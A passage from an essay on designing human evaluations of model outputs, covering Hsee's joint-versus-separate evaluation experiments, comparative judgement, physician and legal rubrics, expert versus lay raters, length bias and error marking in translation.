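Hsee then made this prediction in advance for another case. Students set a salary for a programmer who would work in a made-up language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs, and the other had an average of 3.0 and 70 programs. When Hsee asked them, the students confirmed that they knew their own university's grading scale well but had little idea how many KY programs was a lot. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw only one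 candidate offered an average of $32,700 to the one with high grades and $26,800 to the one with more experience. Students who saw both offered an average of $31,200 to the one with high grades and $33,200 to the one with more experience.

The most useful of these experiments for anyone choosing a format is about CD players. One held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. Hsee told all 202 participants that lower distortion means better sound. Half also read one sentence saying that distortion in most players on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

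| | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range unknown, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| Range known, seen alone | $222 | $177 |
| Range known, seen together | $222 | $186 |

The order flips, as it did for the dictionaries, unless people also read a sentence giving the usual range. With that sentence, people who saw one player gave much the same prices as people who saw two.

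A preference reversal also requires one attribute to be harder to judge than the other. In an experiment with televisions, Hsee first gave picture clarity and warranty as index numbers that nobody could interpret, and people preferred the same television whether they saw one or both. When Hsee explained that the warranty number was a length in months, the preferred television changed depending on whether people saw one or both.

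### What the rater already knows

Hsee and colleagues stress that how hard an attribute is to evaluate depends on what the evaluator knows about it, rather than on the attribute itself. For example, a score on the admission test for business schools is easy to evaluate only for someone who knows how scores are distributed. They showed this by asking 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given a score on a fictional exam. Each student saw one score. Some knew only that higher was better, some knew the average score, and some knew the best and worst scores.

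| What the student knew | Score 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Range is 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew neither the average nor the range rated the worst possible applicant only 0.71 points below the best. Those who knew the average mostly just separated applicants above it from those below it. Those who knew the range told all four scores apart and rated the worst applicant 5.26 points below the best.

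In *General Evaluability Theory*, Hsee and Zhang (2010) broadened this into an account of when people react to differences in something they care about. It has three factors: mode, meaning whether people see the options together or apart; knowledge of the kind that the exam experiment supplied; and the nature of the attribute. The last matters because people can judge some attributes without a reference, as when they feel whether a room is too cold without a thermometer or a second room. Any one of these factors can be enough to make people sensitive to a difference. A rater who knows the field's usual range should therefore depend less on a second answer than one who doesn't.

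A small calculation makes the prediction precise. Suppose a client asks for a memo on how to defend a contract claim, and six defences are available. Memo X covers all six in clumsy prose, and memo Y covers three and reads beautifully. Let $c$ be the number of points by which X deserves to lead for coverage, and $p$ the number by which Y deserves to lead for polish. A rater who sees one memo at a time gives coverage only a fraction $k$ of its proper weight, because they are unsure how many defences to expect. If a second memo removes that uncertainty completely, X's lead is

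$$\text{seen alone: } kc - p \qquad\qquad \text{seen together: } c - p$$

and the second memo moves the judgment by $(1-k)c$. Take $c = 5$ and $p = 2$. For a layperson with $k = 0.2$, X trails by 1 point when seen alone and leads by 3 when seen beside Y. For a lawyer with $k = 0.9$, X leads by 2.5 points alone and by 3 beside Y. The second memo moves the layperson by 4 points and the lawyer by half a point. The order flips for anyone whose $k$ is below $p/c$, or 0.4.

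These numbers are invented, but a team should look for this kind of interaction. In this example, comparisons are worth paying for with laypeople and nearly pointless with lawyers. That result depends on the layperson noticing that X covers more and on the extra coverage being real, and both assumptions often fail for text written by a model.

The exam experiment also suggests that professionals would use more of a rating scale. Students who knew the range gave the weakest applicant a lower mark than uninformed students did, and the strongest a higher one. *The Relationship Between Expertise and Evaluative Extremity* (Brauer et al., 2004) found that whether experts give more extreme ratings depends on their task. One possible reason, from evaluability theory, is that a given difference affects ratings less when the rater has a wide range in mind. For example, twenty points on the business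 school test matter more to someone who thinks scores run from 550 to 650 than to someone who thinks they run from 400 to 800. Similarly, a lawyer who has read some very bad memos may be slow to give any memo the lowest mark.

A middling rating is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who gave it. A pharmacist who gives an answer 3 out of 5 probably thinks it is mediocre, while a lay annotator who gives the same score may not have been able to tell how good it was.

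### Annotators rarely see just one answer

In the strictest experiments on separate evaluation, each person judges only one option, but annotators judge hundreds. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as two ends of a continuum, because someone who judges options one after another may remember the earlier ones and compare. An annotator who rates one answer at a time starts near the separate end and moves toward the joint end as the session goes on.

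Laypeople who rate answers get their sense of the range largely from what the team has shown them so far. An average answer will therefore look good to an annotator whose first fifty answers were poor, while another who began with fifty strong answers will mark it down. Hsee and colleagues cite work by Beattie and Baron in which changing the range affected judgments only of unfamiliar things. Professionals should therefore be less sensitive to the batch, though none of the participants in these experiments was a professional judging work in their own field.

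The CD player example suggests showing lay annotators a very good answer, a very bad one and an average one before they start, and explaining what makes each of them so. This gives everyone the same range to judge against. It takes each annotator a few minutes to read and doesn't require a second answer for every item. The team would still need a professional with the relevant knowledge for an afternoon to pick the examples. It would also have to choose new ones whenever the models improved, since an answer that was excellent for an older model may be ordinary for a newer one.

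People who set up labelling projects may not see why any of this is necessary. Hsee and Zhang's theory also covers when people mispredict how sensitive others will be to a difference. A designer who has spent a week looking at pairs of answers has been working in joint evaluation, so the difference in quality will look obvious to them, and they may expect an annotator who sees only one answer to notice it too.

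### Dealers, shoppers and bundles

If knowing a product well can substitute for seeing a second option, people who trade it for a living should not reverse their preferences when they see only one option. The sports card market offers a test. In *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, List (2002) asked people in that market to value a bundle of 10 cards and a more valuable bundle containing the same 10 plus three of lower quality. People who saw both bundles valued the larger one more highly, but among those who saw only one, the smaller bundle received higher valuations.

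Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, cite List's experiment because the pattern appeared among professional dealers, who know what cards sell for. This counts against the strong form of the prediction, in which knowledge removes the reversal altogether. The result is still compatible with a weaker form, in which knowledge makes the reversal smaller.

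One possible explanation is that knowing the price of a card is different from knowing how to value a mixed bundle. Hsee (1998) found the same pattern with dinnerware. When people saw only one of two sets, they judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set of 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones. They seem to have judged the set by its typical piece instead of adding up the pieces they could use. A dealer who knows every card in a bundle could still judge the bundle by its typical card.

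Lawyers and doctors could also judge an answer differently depending on whether they see it alone or beside another. Suppose one answer makes ten good points and another makes the same ten plus three weak ones. If the weak points do no harm, the second answer is at least as useful, but a professional who sees it alone may mark it down for padding. A professional who compares it with the first might find it more thorough. Which judgment is right depends on whether the reader has to spend time reading the extra points.

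Evidence from ordinary shopping fits the theory better. Stachtiaris, Drichoutis and Klonaris (2011), in *The "more is less" phenomenon in Contingent and Inferred valuation*, adapted List's design to food because most shoppers know food better than sports cards. They interviewed people outside supermarkets, collecting 588 questionnaires in a first experiment and 192 in a second. Some shoppers put a value on a quality product, such as organic olive oil. Others put a value on the same product with a smaller amount of a lesser one attached, and a third group saw both offers. They call the effect strong if people who see only one offer value the smaller offer more, and weak if those people value the two equally. In both cases, people who see both offers prefer the larger. The shoppers showed only weak effects.

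Familiarity may be the reason, but the two studies differ in other ways. Olive oil isn't a collectible, and the shoppers named prices they didn't have to pay. A cleaner test would use one product and compare people who know it well with people who don't.

Market experience does not necessarily remove inconsistencies either. Loomes and colleagues had people trade repeatedly and looked at two well-known inconsistencies. People usually demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, and that gap shrank with practice. They also often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, and then put a higher price on the bet they turned down. That inconsistency did not fade. Years in a profession may likewise remove some inconsistencies in judgment but not others, depending on the feedback the work provides.

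### Choosing an answer and scoring it

In the dictionary reversal, everyone named a price and only the number of dictionaries they saw at once changed, whereas in the bet reversal the response changed from a choice to a price. Psychologists call the first a change in evaluation mode (whether people see one option or several) and the second a change in evaluation scale (what people have to state about the options).

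People comparing model outputs usually see the answers together and choose between them, while people rating outputs usually see and score one at a time. The earliest demonstration of a reversal between joint and separate evaluation, by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), also varied both what people saw and whether they chose or rated. It asked people to consider ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. When they chose between two settlements, 75% preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Seeing the alternative probably made the extra $100 more noticeable, but being asked to choose might also have contributed.

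Psychologists have two standard explanations for the effect of changing the scale. According to the prominence principle, people give the most important attribute more weight when choosing than in a task such as matching, where they adjust one option until it is as good as another. According to the compatibility principle, people give an attribute more weight when their response uses the same units, so dollar prizes matter more to them when they name a price in dollars. Prominence can't explain the CD players, because telling people the range of distortion doesn't make sound quality more important. Prominence might still affect annotators who have to pick a winner and then justify the choice to themselves.

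A team can separate the effect of seeing a second answer from the effect of the response type by adding a third format, in which raters see both answers and score each from 1 to 5. Any change from the scores raters give when they see one answer at a time comes from having something to compare with. Any disagreement between the side-by-side scores and a simple choice between the same answers comes from the type of response. Side-by-side scoring also keeps information that a choice loses, since a rater can give both answers a 1.

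### Comparative judgement in schools

For years, teachers have used comparisons to mark students' work. In comparative judgement, an assessor reads pairs of essays and decides which essay in each pair is better. A statistical model, usually Bradley-Terry or a similar one, turns the decisions of many assessors into a score for each essay. Assessors don't have to decide what deserves a B, so their decisions can be combined even if they disagree about what a B is.

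Verhavert and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement*, combined results from 49 comparative judgement assessments. Reliability is roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects stable differences between pieces of work rather than chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37. Since each comparison involves two pieces, marking 100 essays takes 600 decisions at 12 comparisons per essay and 1,500 at 30.

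Few preference datasets come close to this. Typically, an answer appears in only one pair, judged by a handful of people. The reliability that schools get from comparative judgement comes largely from repetition, so it is little evidence that a single label on a single pair is reliable. A reward model can partly compensate by learning patterns across thousands of prompts, but a team needs more votes to tell whether one particular answer is better than another.

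The meta-analysis also found that assessments by experts and fellow students were more likely than those by novices to reach the point where further comparisons added little. A team using novices should therefore be slower to assume it has collected enough comparisons.

Sims and colleagues (2020) come closer to addressing whether format and expertise interact. In *Rubric Rating with MFRM versus Randomly Distributed Comparative Judgment*, they had novice and experienced raters assess essays by learners of English, and checked both methods against earlier ratings of the same essays. They concluded that comparative judgement could be as reliable as scoring with a rubric and might be more practical, though it would not suit every context. That is encouraging for a school short of trained markers. But essays by language learners differ in ways that a fluent reader can see, so novices who can rank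 them may not be able to rank more specialized material, such as tax advice.

### Stories and chatbot answers

In judgments of model outputs, the clearest sign of the predicted interaction comes from ratings of fiction. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had English teachers and crowdworkers rate stories written by people and by a model. The teachers rated the human stories higher, but the crowdworkers failed to tell them from the model's, despite strict recruitment filters. The crowdworkers' ratings improved when they saw a model's story next to a human one. They were still rating the stories, not choosing between them, so the improvement came from seeing the two together.

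This is roughly what evaluability theory predicts. The teachers had read enough writing to know the range, while the crowdworkers needed to see a human story to know what a good one looked like. But the result is five years old, and models then wrote badly enough that a human story was a safe benchmark. In the 2025 study of literary excerpts by Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers preferred the model's excerpt more than half the time. Seeing a human story beside a current model's might therefore no longer show lay annotators what "better" means. Teachers are also only moderately expert, closer to Kaufman's quasi-experts than to novelists.

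For chatbot answers, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared the formats in *Peering Through Preferences*. They collected ratings of single answers and rankings of pairs, then checked whether both favoured the same answer. The two disagreed about 60% of the time, whether the annotators were people or a language model. HelpSteer2's annotators, who gave both labels in one sitting, were far more consistent.

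Part of the explanation was that human annotators rated denser answers higher, but preferred the more accurate answer when they compared two. Annotators can see density in a single answer, while accuracy may be easier to judge when another answer states something different. Most people would also call accuracy more important, so the result is consistent with both evaluability and prominence.

The format also influenced which training method appeared to work better. Bansal and colleagues used rankings to improve one model and ratings to improve another. The model trained on rankings did better when judges compared each model's answers with a reference answer, but not when they rated the answers one at a time. A team that trains and tests with the same format may therefore be measuring partly how well the model has adapted to that format. The models of 2023 were much weaker than current ones,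 so the size of the disagreement may have changed, but the risk of using the same format for training and testing remains.

Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that language model judges were more easily misled when comparing answers than when scoring them one at a time. They altered answers to include features that a judge might like but that do not make an answer better, such as a more assertive tone. These changes flipped about 35% of the comparisons but only 9% of the absolute scores. Some of that difference may be mechanical, because a small change in preference can decide a close comparison without moving a score to the next whole number. We can't assume that people behave the same way, but the result applies directly to the many teams that use models as judges.

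None of these studies had domain professionals and lay annotators judge the same specialised outputs in both formats.

### When a second answer doesn't help

Hsee's students could see the number of entries and only had trouble judging whether it was a good number. A lay annotator reading medical advice often can't see the relevant attribute at all. They can't tell from the words "Take 200–400 mg with food" that the dose is dangerous for someone on warfarin, even with another answer beside it.

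To include the rater's expertise in the earlier calculation, let $d$ be the share of the true difference that the rater perceives. The better answer's lead is then $dkc - p$ when the answers are rated one at a time and $dc - p$ when they are compared side by side. If $d$ is zero, the lead is $-p$ in both formats, so the better answer loses by the full value of the other answer's charm.

A second answer can also help by exposing a contradiction, which the formula doesn't account for. If one answer allows ibuprofen and the other warns against it, a layperson who sees both learns that one of them must be wrong. This is useful if the annotator has the time and permission to look it up. An annotator with thirty seconds and no browser is likely to choose the answer that sounds more confident. If both answers make the same mistake, which is quite possible when they come from the same model, the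 annotator won't see a contradiction.

Comparisons can also make a rater's mistakes worse. *On preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (Sunstein, 2018) notes that a characteristic people ignore in separate evaluation may become decisive in joint evaluation. That is an improvement only if the characteristic matters, and length often doesn't. Few people know how long an answer about drug interactions should be, so they can't tell whether a 300-word answer is long when they see it alone. Next to a 150-word answer, it is clearly twice as long, just as one dictionary clearly had twice the entries. Comparison helped students notice the better dictionary, but it could also teach a reward model to favor padded answers.

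In the contract memo example, suppose that three of the six defences in memo X rest on statutes that do not exist. A layperson who saw X alone might correctly mark it down, though only for its clumsy prose. If they instead see it beside Y, they notice that it covers twice as much and wrongly prefer it. A lawyer who checks the citations will catch the problem in either format.

In JudgmentBench, much of the lawyers' advantage in picking the better document was associated with its length. This gives some reason to doubt that professionals are less easily swayed by length, although in theory they should be, because they know how long such a document usually is.

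The table below shows which format suits which rater. "Evidence" means someone has tested the format with roughly that kind of rater, and "theory" means the advice follows from evaluability or simple logic.

| What the team needs to judge | Lay annotators | Domain professionals |
|---|---|---|
| A quality the rater can see but cannot place on a scale, such as how good a story is | Side by side. *Evidence:* students pricing goods; crowdworkers rating stories | Either format. *Theory*, with some support from the English teachers; the card dealers count against it |
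| The same quality, when a second answer for every item costs too much | One at a time, after seeing good, bad and average examples. *Evidence* from CD players; *theory* for text | One at a time. *Theory* |
| A ranking of many pieces of general writing | Many comparisons of each piece. *Evidence:* novice raters of learners' essays | Many comparisons or a rubric. *Evidence:* experienced raters of the same essays |
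| Answers that differ mainly in length, tone or layout | One at a time. *Theory;* the direct evidence comes from model judges | One at a time if they are short of time, otherwise either. *Theory* |
| Errors that take specialist knowledge to see | Neither format, unless they can look things up. *Theory* | Either format, with time to check. *Theory* |
| Whether an answer is good enough to use at all | A rating, for qualities they can judge. *Theory:* a choice cannot show that both answers are bad | A rating. *Theory*, for the same reason |

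## Scoring by criteria: rubrics, separate dimensions and marked errors

A comparison or a mark out of five doesn't show what the rater based it on. If a lawyer prefers one contract memo to another, the developers can't tell whether the preferred memo had better reasoning, covered more defences or just had tidier headings, so they don't know what to fix in the other one. When scoring by criteria, raters judge these qualities separately. A team can give them a rubric, ask them to rate a few broad dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, or have them mark each error in the text.

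Separate scores are also easier to check. If a rater reports that a memo leaves out a filing deadline, a colleague can search the memo for it, whereas checking "memo X is better" requires judging both memos again. Once a professional has written the criteria, a lower-paid rater or a language model can apply them.

However, a rubric covers only what its author thought to list. An answer that met every criterion in the warfarin rubric would get full marks even if it left the warning about bleeding until its twelfth paragraph. The author can add a criterion after seeing this happen, but some qualities are hard to list. Yang and colleagues give persuasive force and strategic judgment as examples of qualities that experienced lawyers recognise but struggle to spell out in advance.

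Raters also don't necessarily judge the criteria separately. In what psychologists call a halo effect, an overall impression influences the scores for the parts, so a lawyer who admires a memo might give it full marks for precision without checking the quotations. Ten scores from that lawyer contain little more information than one, even though they appear to be independent.

### Rubrics written by physicians

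HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own rubric written by physicians. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain the scoring in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A grader decides which criteria the response meets, adds up their points and divides the sum by the total positive points available. A negative result becomes zero.

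In one of their examples, a clinician has a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and whose blood pressure is dropping.

| Criterion | Points | Did the response meet it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | Yes | +7 |
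| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The response gets −3 out of a possible 25, which becomes a score of 0. If it had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have got 17 out of 25, or 0.68. The rubric counts the same omission twice, as 10 points not earned and as 10 points lost. That may well be right in an emergency, but it is a clinical judgment the rubric's author built into the weights, and the grader cannot change it.

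In HealthBench, physicians write the criteria and a language model usually applies them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used a language model to apply these rubrics to 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The median number of criteria per summary was 12. About 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation, and about 30% described something the response should avoid.

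HealthBench compared the model's grading with physicians' grading on 34 criteria that recur across many conversations and reported a macro-F1 score of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* got 0.707 on a sample of the same data. Macro-F1 averages how accurately the grader identifies criteria that a response met and criteria that it didn't. A perfect grader would score 1, and tossing a coin would score about 0.5 at best. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because no grader can match two physicians who contradict each other. The comparison covers only the recurring criteria, and the more specialised ones that physicians wrote for a single conversation could be harder for a model to apply.

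The length of a rubric matters too. In a pilot for *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, physicians found that short rubrics missed the core of a case, while long ones spread the score over minor details. They settled on 30 criteria. *MedDialogRubrics* (2026) shortens a long list by having three experts vote on each proposed criterion and keeping those that at least two support. The team then merges overlapping criteria so that the rubric doesn't accidentally count something twice.

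Narrow criteria can make scores more repeatable. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), evaluators scored medical consultations on broad general ratings and on items written for each case, which described what earns 0, 1 or 2 points. The case-specific items tended to give more consistent rankings when the encounters were repeated.

### Lawyers with a rubric and without one

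Yang and colleagues tested whether rubric scores identify the better work. They took 30 tasks from a collection by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. One task was to read a complaint and draft questions for a first client interview, and another was to rewrite an indemnification clause in the client's favour. Each task came with a rubric that legal experts had written and other legal experts had reviewed.

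The experiment went like this:

1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 50 documents per task at each of three intended quality levels: intermediate, good and excellent.
2. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level.
3. The lawyer either scored all three with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs.
4. The format alternated from one task to the next, so no lawyer judged the same task in both formats.

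The 51 lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| How often the intended better document came out ahead (ties count as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.91 | 0.15 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first row. The gap between the formats is 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6). Each task took three judgments in either format, which came to about 6 minutes per task for comparisons and about 14 for rubrics.

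The contrast in the last row looks much larger, mainly because of pooling. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling helped the rubric scores much less. Even the average scores put two quality levels in the intended order on only 53% to 60% of tasks, which is hard to distinguish from chance. If the criteria don't capture the difference between two documents, averaging scores from more lawyers won't reveal it.

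The rubrics' individual criteria often failed to separate excellent documents from intermediate ones. When the team compared their scores on the same criterion, the scores were equal 75.4% of the time. The excellent document scored higher in 14.1% of cases and lower in 10.5%, so when the scores differed, they favoured the excellent document only 57% of the time. One rubric had just two criteria. In five rubrics that the team examined closely, most items dealt with completeness. Perhaps both documents mentioned the relevant exception and got the point, though only the excellent one worked out what it meant for the client. A rubric with a criterion for that analysis might have done better, so the result is evidence against these rubrics more than against rubrics in general.

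A grader's deductions can also cancel out differences that a rubric detects. Using the same rubrics, GPT-5.4 gave intermediate, good and excellent documents an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points and deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0. The totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent documents came last. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked excellent above intermediate on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing deductions from the lawyers' scores made little difference.

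Two companies with a stake in evaluating legal AI took part. Harvey supplied the tasks and rubrics, and Snorkel AI, which provides expert-labelled data, recruited 40 of the lawyers. Each company had one of the paper's nine authors. The result does not favour Harvey, since its own rubrics did worse. But the tasks come from commercial work at large American law firms, so the findings may not apply to other areas such as family or criminal law.

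### What happened when the weaker document was longer

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the document that was meant to be better was also the longer one. Someone with no legal training could have scored 99.3% by always choosing the longer document, over 30 points more than the lawyers scored. This is a serious problem for the study's measure of success, because a lawyer could do well on it either by recognising good work or just by preferring long memos.

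For its length check, the team had 12 of the lawyers return to pairs they had judged before. The excellent document stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent memo had 2,000 words and the intermediate memo 1,000, the new intermediate memo had about 3,000.

| Pair | Judgments | Chose excellent when it was longer | Chose excellent when it was shorter |
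|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All pairs | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Once the weaker document was longer, the lawyers preferred it more often than not. Yang and colleagues estimate the role of length with a simple model. Let $L$ be the number of percentage points that being longer adds to the excellent document's share, and $Q$ the points that it gains for everything else. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of $L$:

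$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad\qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

Solving these gives $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$. If the two documents had been equally long, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, although the figures come from different sets of documents.

The estimate is rough, since the share of the lawyers' original advantage that remains after accounting for length could be anywhere from about 6% to 57%. It also depends on the assumption that rewriting changed only length, but a memo that has tripled in size may contain useful new analysis. The team repeated only the comparisons. Scores from a rubric that emphasizes completeness might also have shifted towards the longer documents, so it is still unknown which format would do better on documents of equal length.

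The time saving needs a similar caution. In half of the original comparisons the documents differed by nearly 600 words or more. Reading the extra words alone would take over two minutes at an ordinary pace, yet the median comparison took 1.9 minutes in total. Each document appeared in two comparisons, so the lawyers didn't have to read everything from scratch each time, but some of them probably skimmed. (Hurrying did not help them, at least. Lawyers who took longer than the median were right in 70.8% of comparisons, against 64.9% for the faster ones.)

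### Years of practice

The lawyers' experience ranged widely enough to ask whether the better format depends on it.

| Years of practice | Lawyers | Comparison | Rubric | Advantage of comparison (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% | 9.7 |
| 4 to 7 | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% | 18.7 |
| 8 to 11 | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% | 12.0 |
| 12 to 15 | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% | 17.2 |
| 16 to 19 | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% | 8.6 |
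| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% | 5.0 |

(Two lawyers did not report their experience, and the advantages come from unrounded figures.)

Comparisons did better in every group, by 18.7 points among lawyers with 4 to 7 years of practice and by 5.0 among those with 20 or more. This is weak evidence that comparisons help junior lawyers more, because the advantage doesn't shrink steadily with experience, some groups contain only three people, and individual lawyers differed a lot.

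The most senior lawyers also had the lowest scores in both formats. If a group hardly recovers the intended order, neither format can have much advantage over the other. These lawyers may have been less careful than their juniors, or their own ideas about quality may not have matched the instructions given to the model. They may also have been less impressed by length, in which case a low score would reflect better judgment. Too few lawyers took part in the length check to settle this.

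### Ranking research reports and rating their parts

An overall preference is a poor substitute for asking raters directly about a particular quality. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, a study from the Allen Institute for AI, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts judge long reports with citations that AI research tools had written in answer to scientific questions. The experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, came from the freelancing platform Upwork.

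In the simpler task, an expert read three reports on the same question and ranked them, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes. In the longer task, which took 90 minutes in total, the expert ranked the reports overall, flagged irrelevant passages, rated how well each report covered the expected points, and checked whether the citations supported five to eight central claims.

The researchers tested whether a language model that scored the same reports on four criteria agreed with the experts. The model's citation precision score is the share of citations that support their claims, and its citation recall score is the share of claims with full support. The table shows how often the model's score on each criterion and the expert's judgment favoured the same report in a pair or both indicated a tie. "Near" experts had picked questions close to their own field, while "Deep" experts had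 written their own questions on topics they knew intimately.

| Model's score | Near: expert's overall ranking | Near: expert's rating of the same criterion | Deep: expert's overall ranking | Deep: expert's rating of the same criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
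| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

The biggest change was in coverage, where the model's score matched the experts' overall ranking only a quarter of the time but matched their ratings of coverage about 60% of the time. For the average of all four criteria, the longer task made almost no difference. A team therefore needs to ask about coverage if it wants to know whether its model covers a topic properly, but it can skip the extra 40 minutes if it only wants to know which report is better.

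This is partly because the experts cared about different things. One expert's rankings followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether citations supported the claims. On a larger set of randomly assigned questions, two experts who ranked the same reports agreed on 55.0% of pairs. The reasons for the disagreements would not have been clear without the separate ratings.

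Judgments can differ even when a question covers only one criterion. In the main study, the experts and the model each chose which claims to check. When Hwang and colleagues gave 15 other researchers the same 80 claims that the model had assessed, the researchers and the model agreed on 69% of claims and 75% of citations. When they disagreed about a claim, the researcher usually thought the model had accepted it too easily. All of these figures measure agreement with a model, not accuracy.

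The paper also concludes that depth of expertise matters, and that model judges resemble near-experts more than deep experts. The evidence for this is weak. Agreement on the average score was 65.0% across 60 pairs in the near-expert condition and 57.3% across 75 pairs in the deep-expert condition. That difference is smaller than its standard error, even if every pair is treated as independent. The two conditions also used different questions and research tools, and the deep-expert condition had one more expert.

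In a follow-up, the experts reviewed 151 passages where they and the model had disagreed about relevance, and saw the model's reasoning where it was available. In both conditions they insisted on their own verdict only about 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts were more likely to switch to the model's verdict, and deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective. People who know a subject less well may be easier to persuade, so it seems wise to collect raters' scores before showing them a model's verdict.

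### Marking errors in translations

Error marking is more specific than rubric scoring, because the rater has to point to the words that are wrong. Its history in machine translation also shows how easily a team can attribute a result to the format when the raters caused it.

Crowdworkers, who had long judged translations in WMT, the yearly machine translation competition, tend to be lenient. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a study across 11 languages in which crowdworkers rated machine translations higher than professional translators did and corrected very little, perhaps because they missed subtle faults.

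In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in the competition's entries instead. Each minor error took 1 point off the score, each major error 5, each completely garbled passage 25, and each minor punctuation error 0.1. The new ranking differed greatly from the official one. For Chinese to English, the two were negatively correlated, and human translations moved to the top.

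This seems like a triumph for error marking, but the new evaluation had changed the raters as well as the format. In the official Chinese–English evaluation, crowdworkers had also compared each entry with a reference translation, without using the Chinese source. Fortunately, the team also collected plain ratings from 0 to 6, both from crowdworkers and from professionals. These are the resulting ranks for three of the ten Chinese–English translations:

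| | Crowdworkers, rating | Professionals, rating | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Human translation B | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| THUNLP (a machine system) | 1st | 7th | 7th |

Replacing the crowdworkers with professionals changed the ranking, but switching from ratings to error marking had little effect. The English–German results, which show the same pattern, included a human translation that paraphrased the text as freely as possible. Crowdworkers ranked it fifth, while the professionals ranked it third in both formats, ahead of every machine translation. The crowdworkers seem to have preferred literal translations, which are easier to check.

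Error marking mattered more for single passages, where professional ratings in the two formats had a rank correlation of only about 0.5. Some of that disagreement may come from using different translators for each format. Each passage also had three professional ratings but only one from the crowd. No crowdworkers marked errors, so the design cannot test for an interaction between expertise and format. Having to point to a mistake might have made crowdworkers more careful, or they might have marked every free translation as wrong.

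Freitag and colleagues tried different penalties for major errors and chose 5 because it gave a stable ranking that still separated the systems. This is a sensible statistical reason, but a major error doesn't necessarily do five times as much harm as a minor one. In a patient leaflet, a wrong dose might deserve a far larger penalty.

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) changed only the format. The same three professional translators judged each translation in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking anything.

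| | Errors in one translation | Errors in two, side by side | Choosing the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Consistency in marking an error that both translations share, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| The same, English–German | 45% | 79% | – |
| Time per translation | – | about 20% more | about 60% less |

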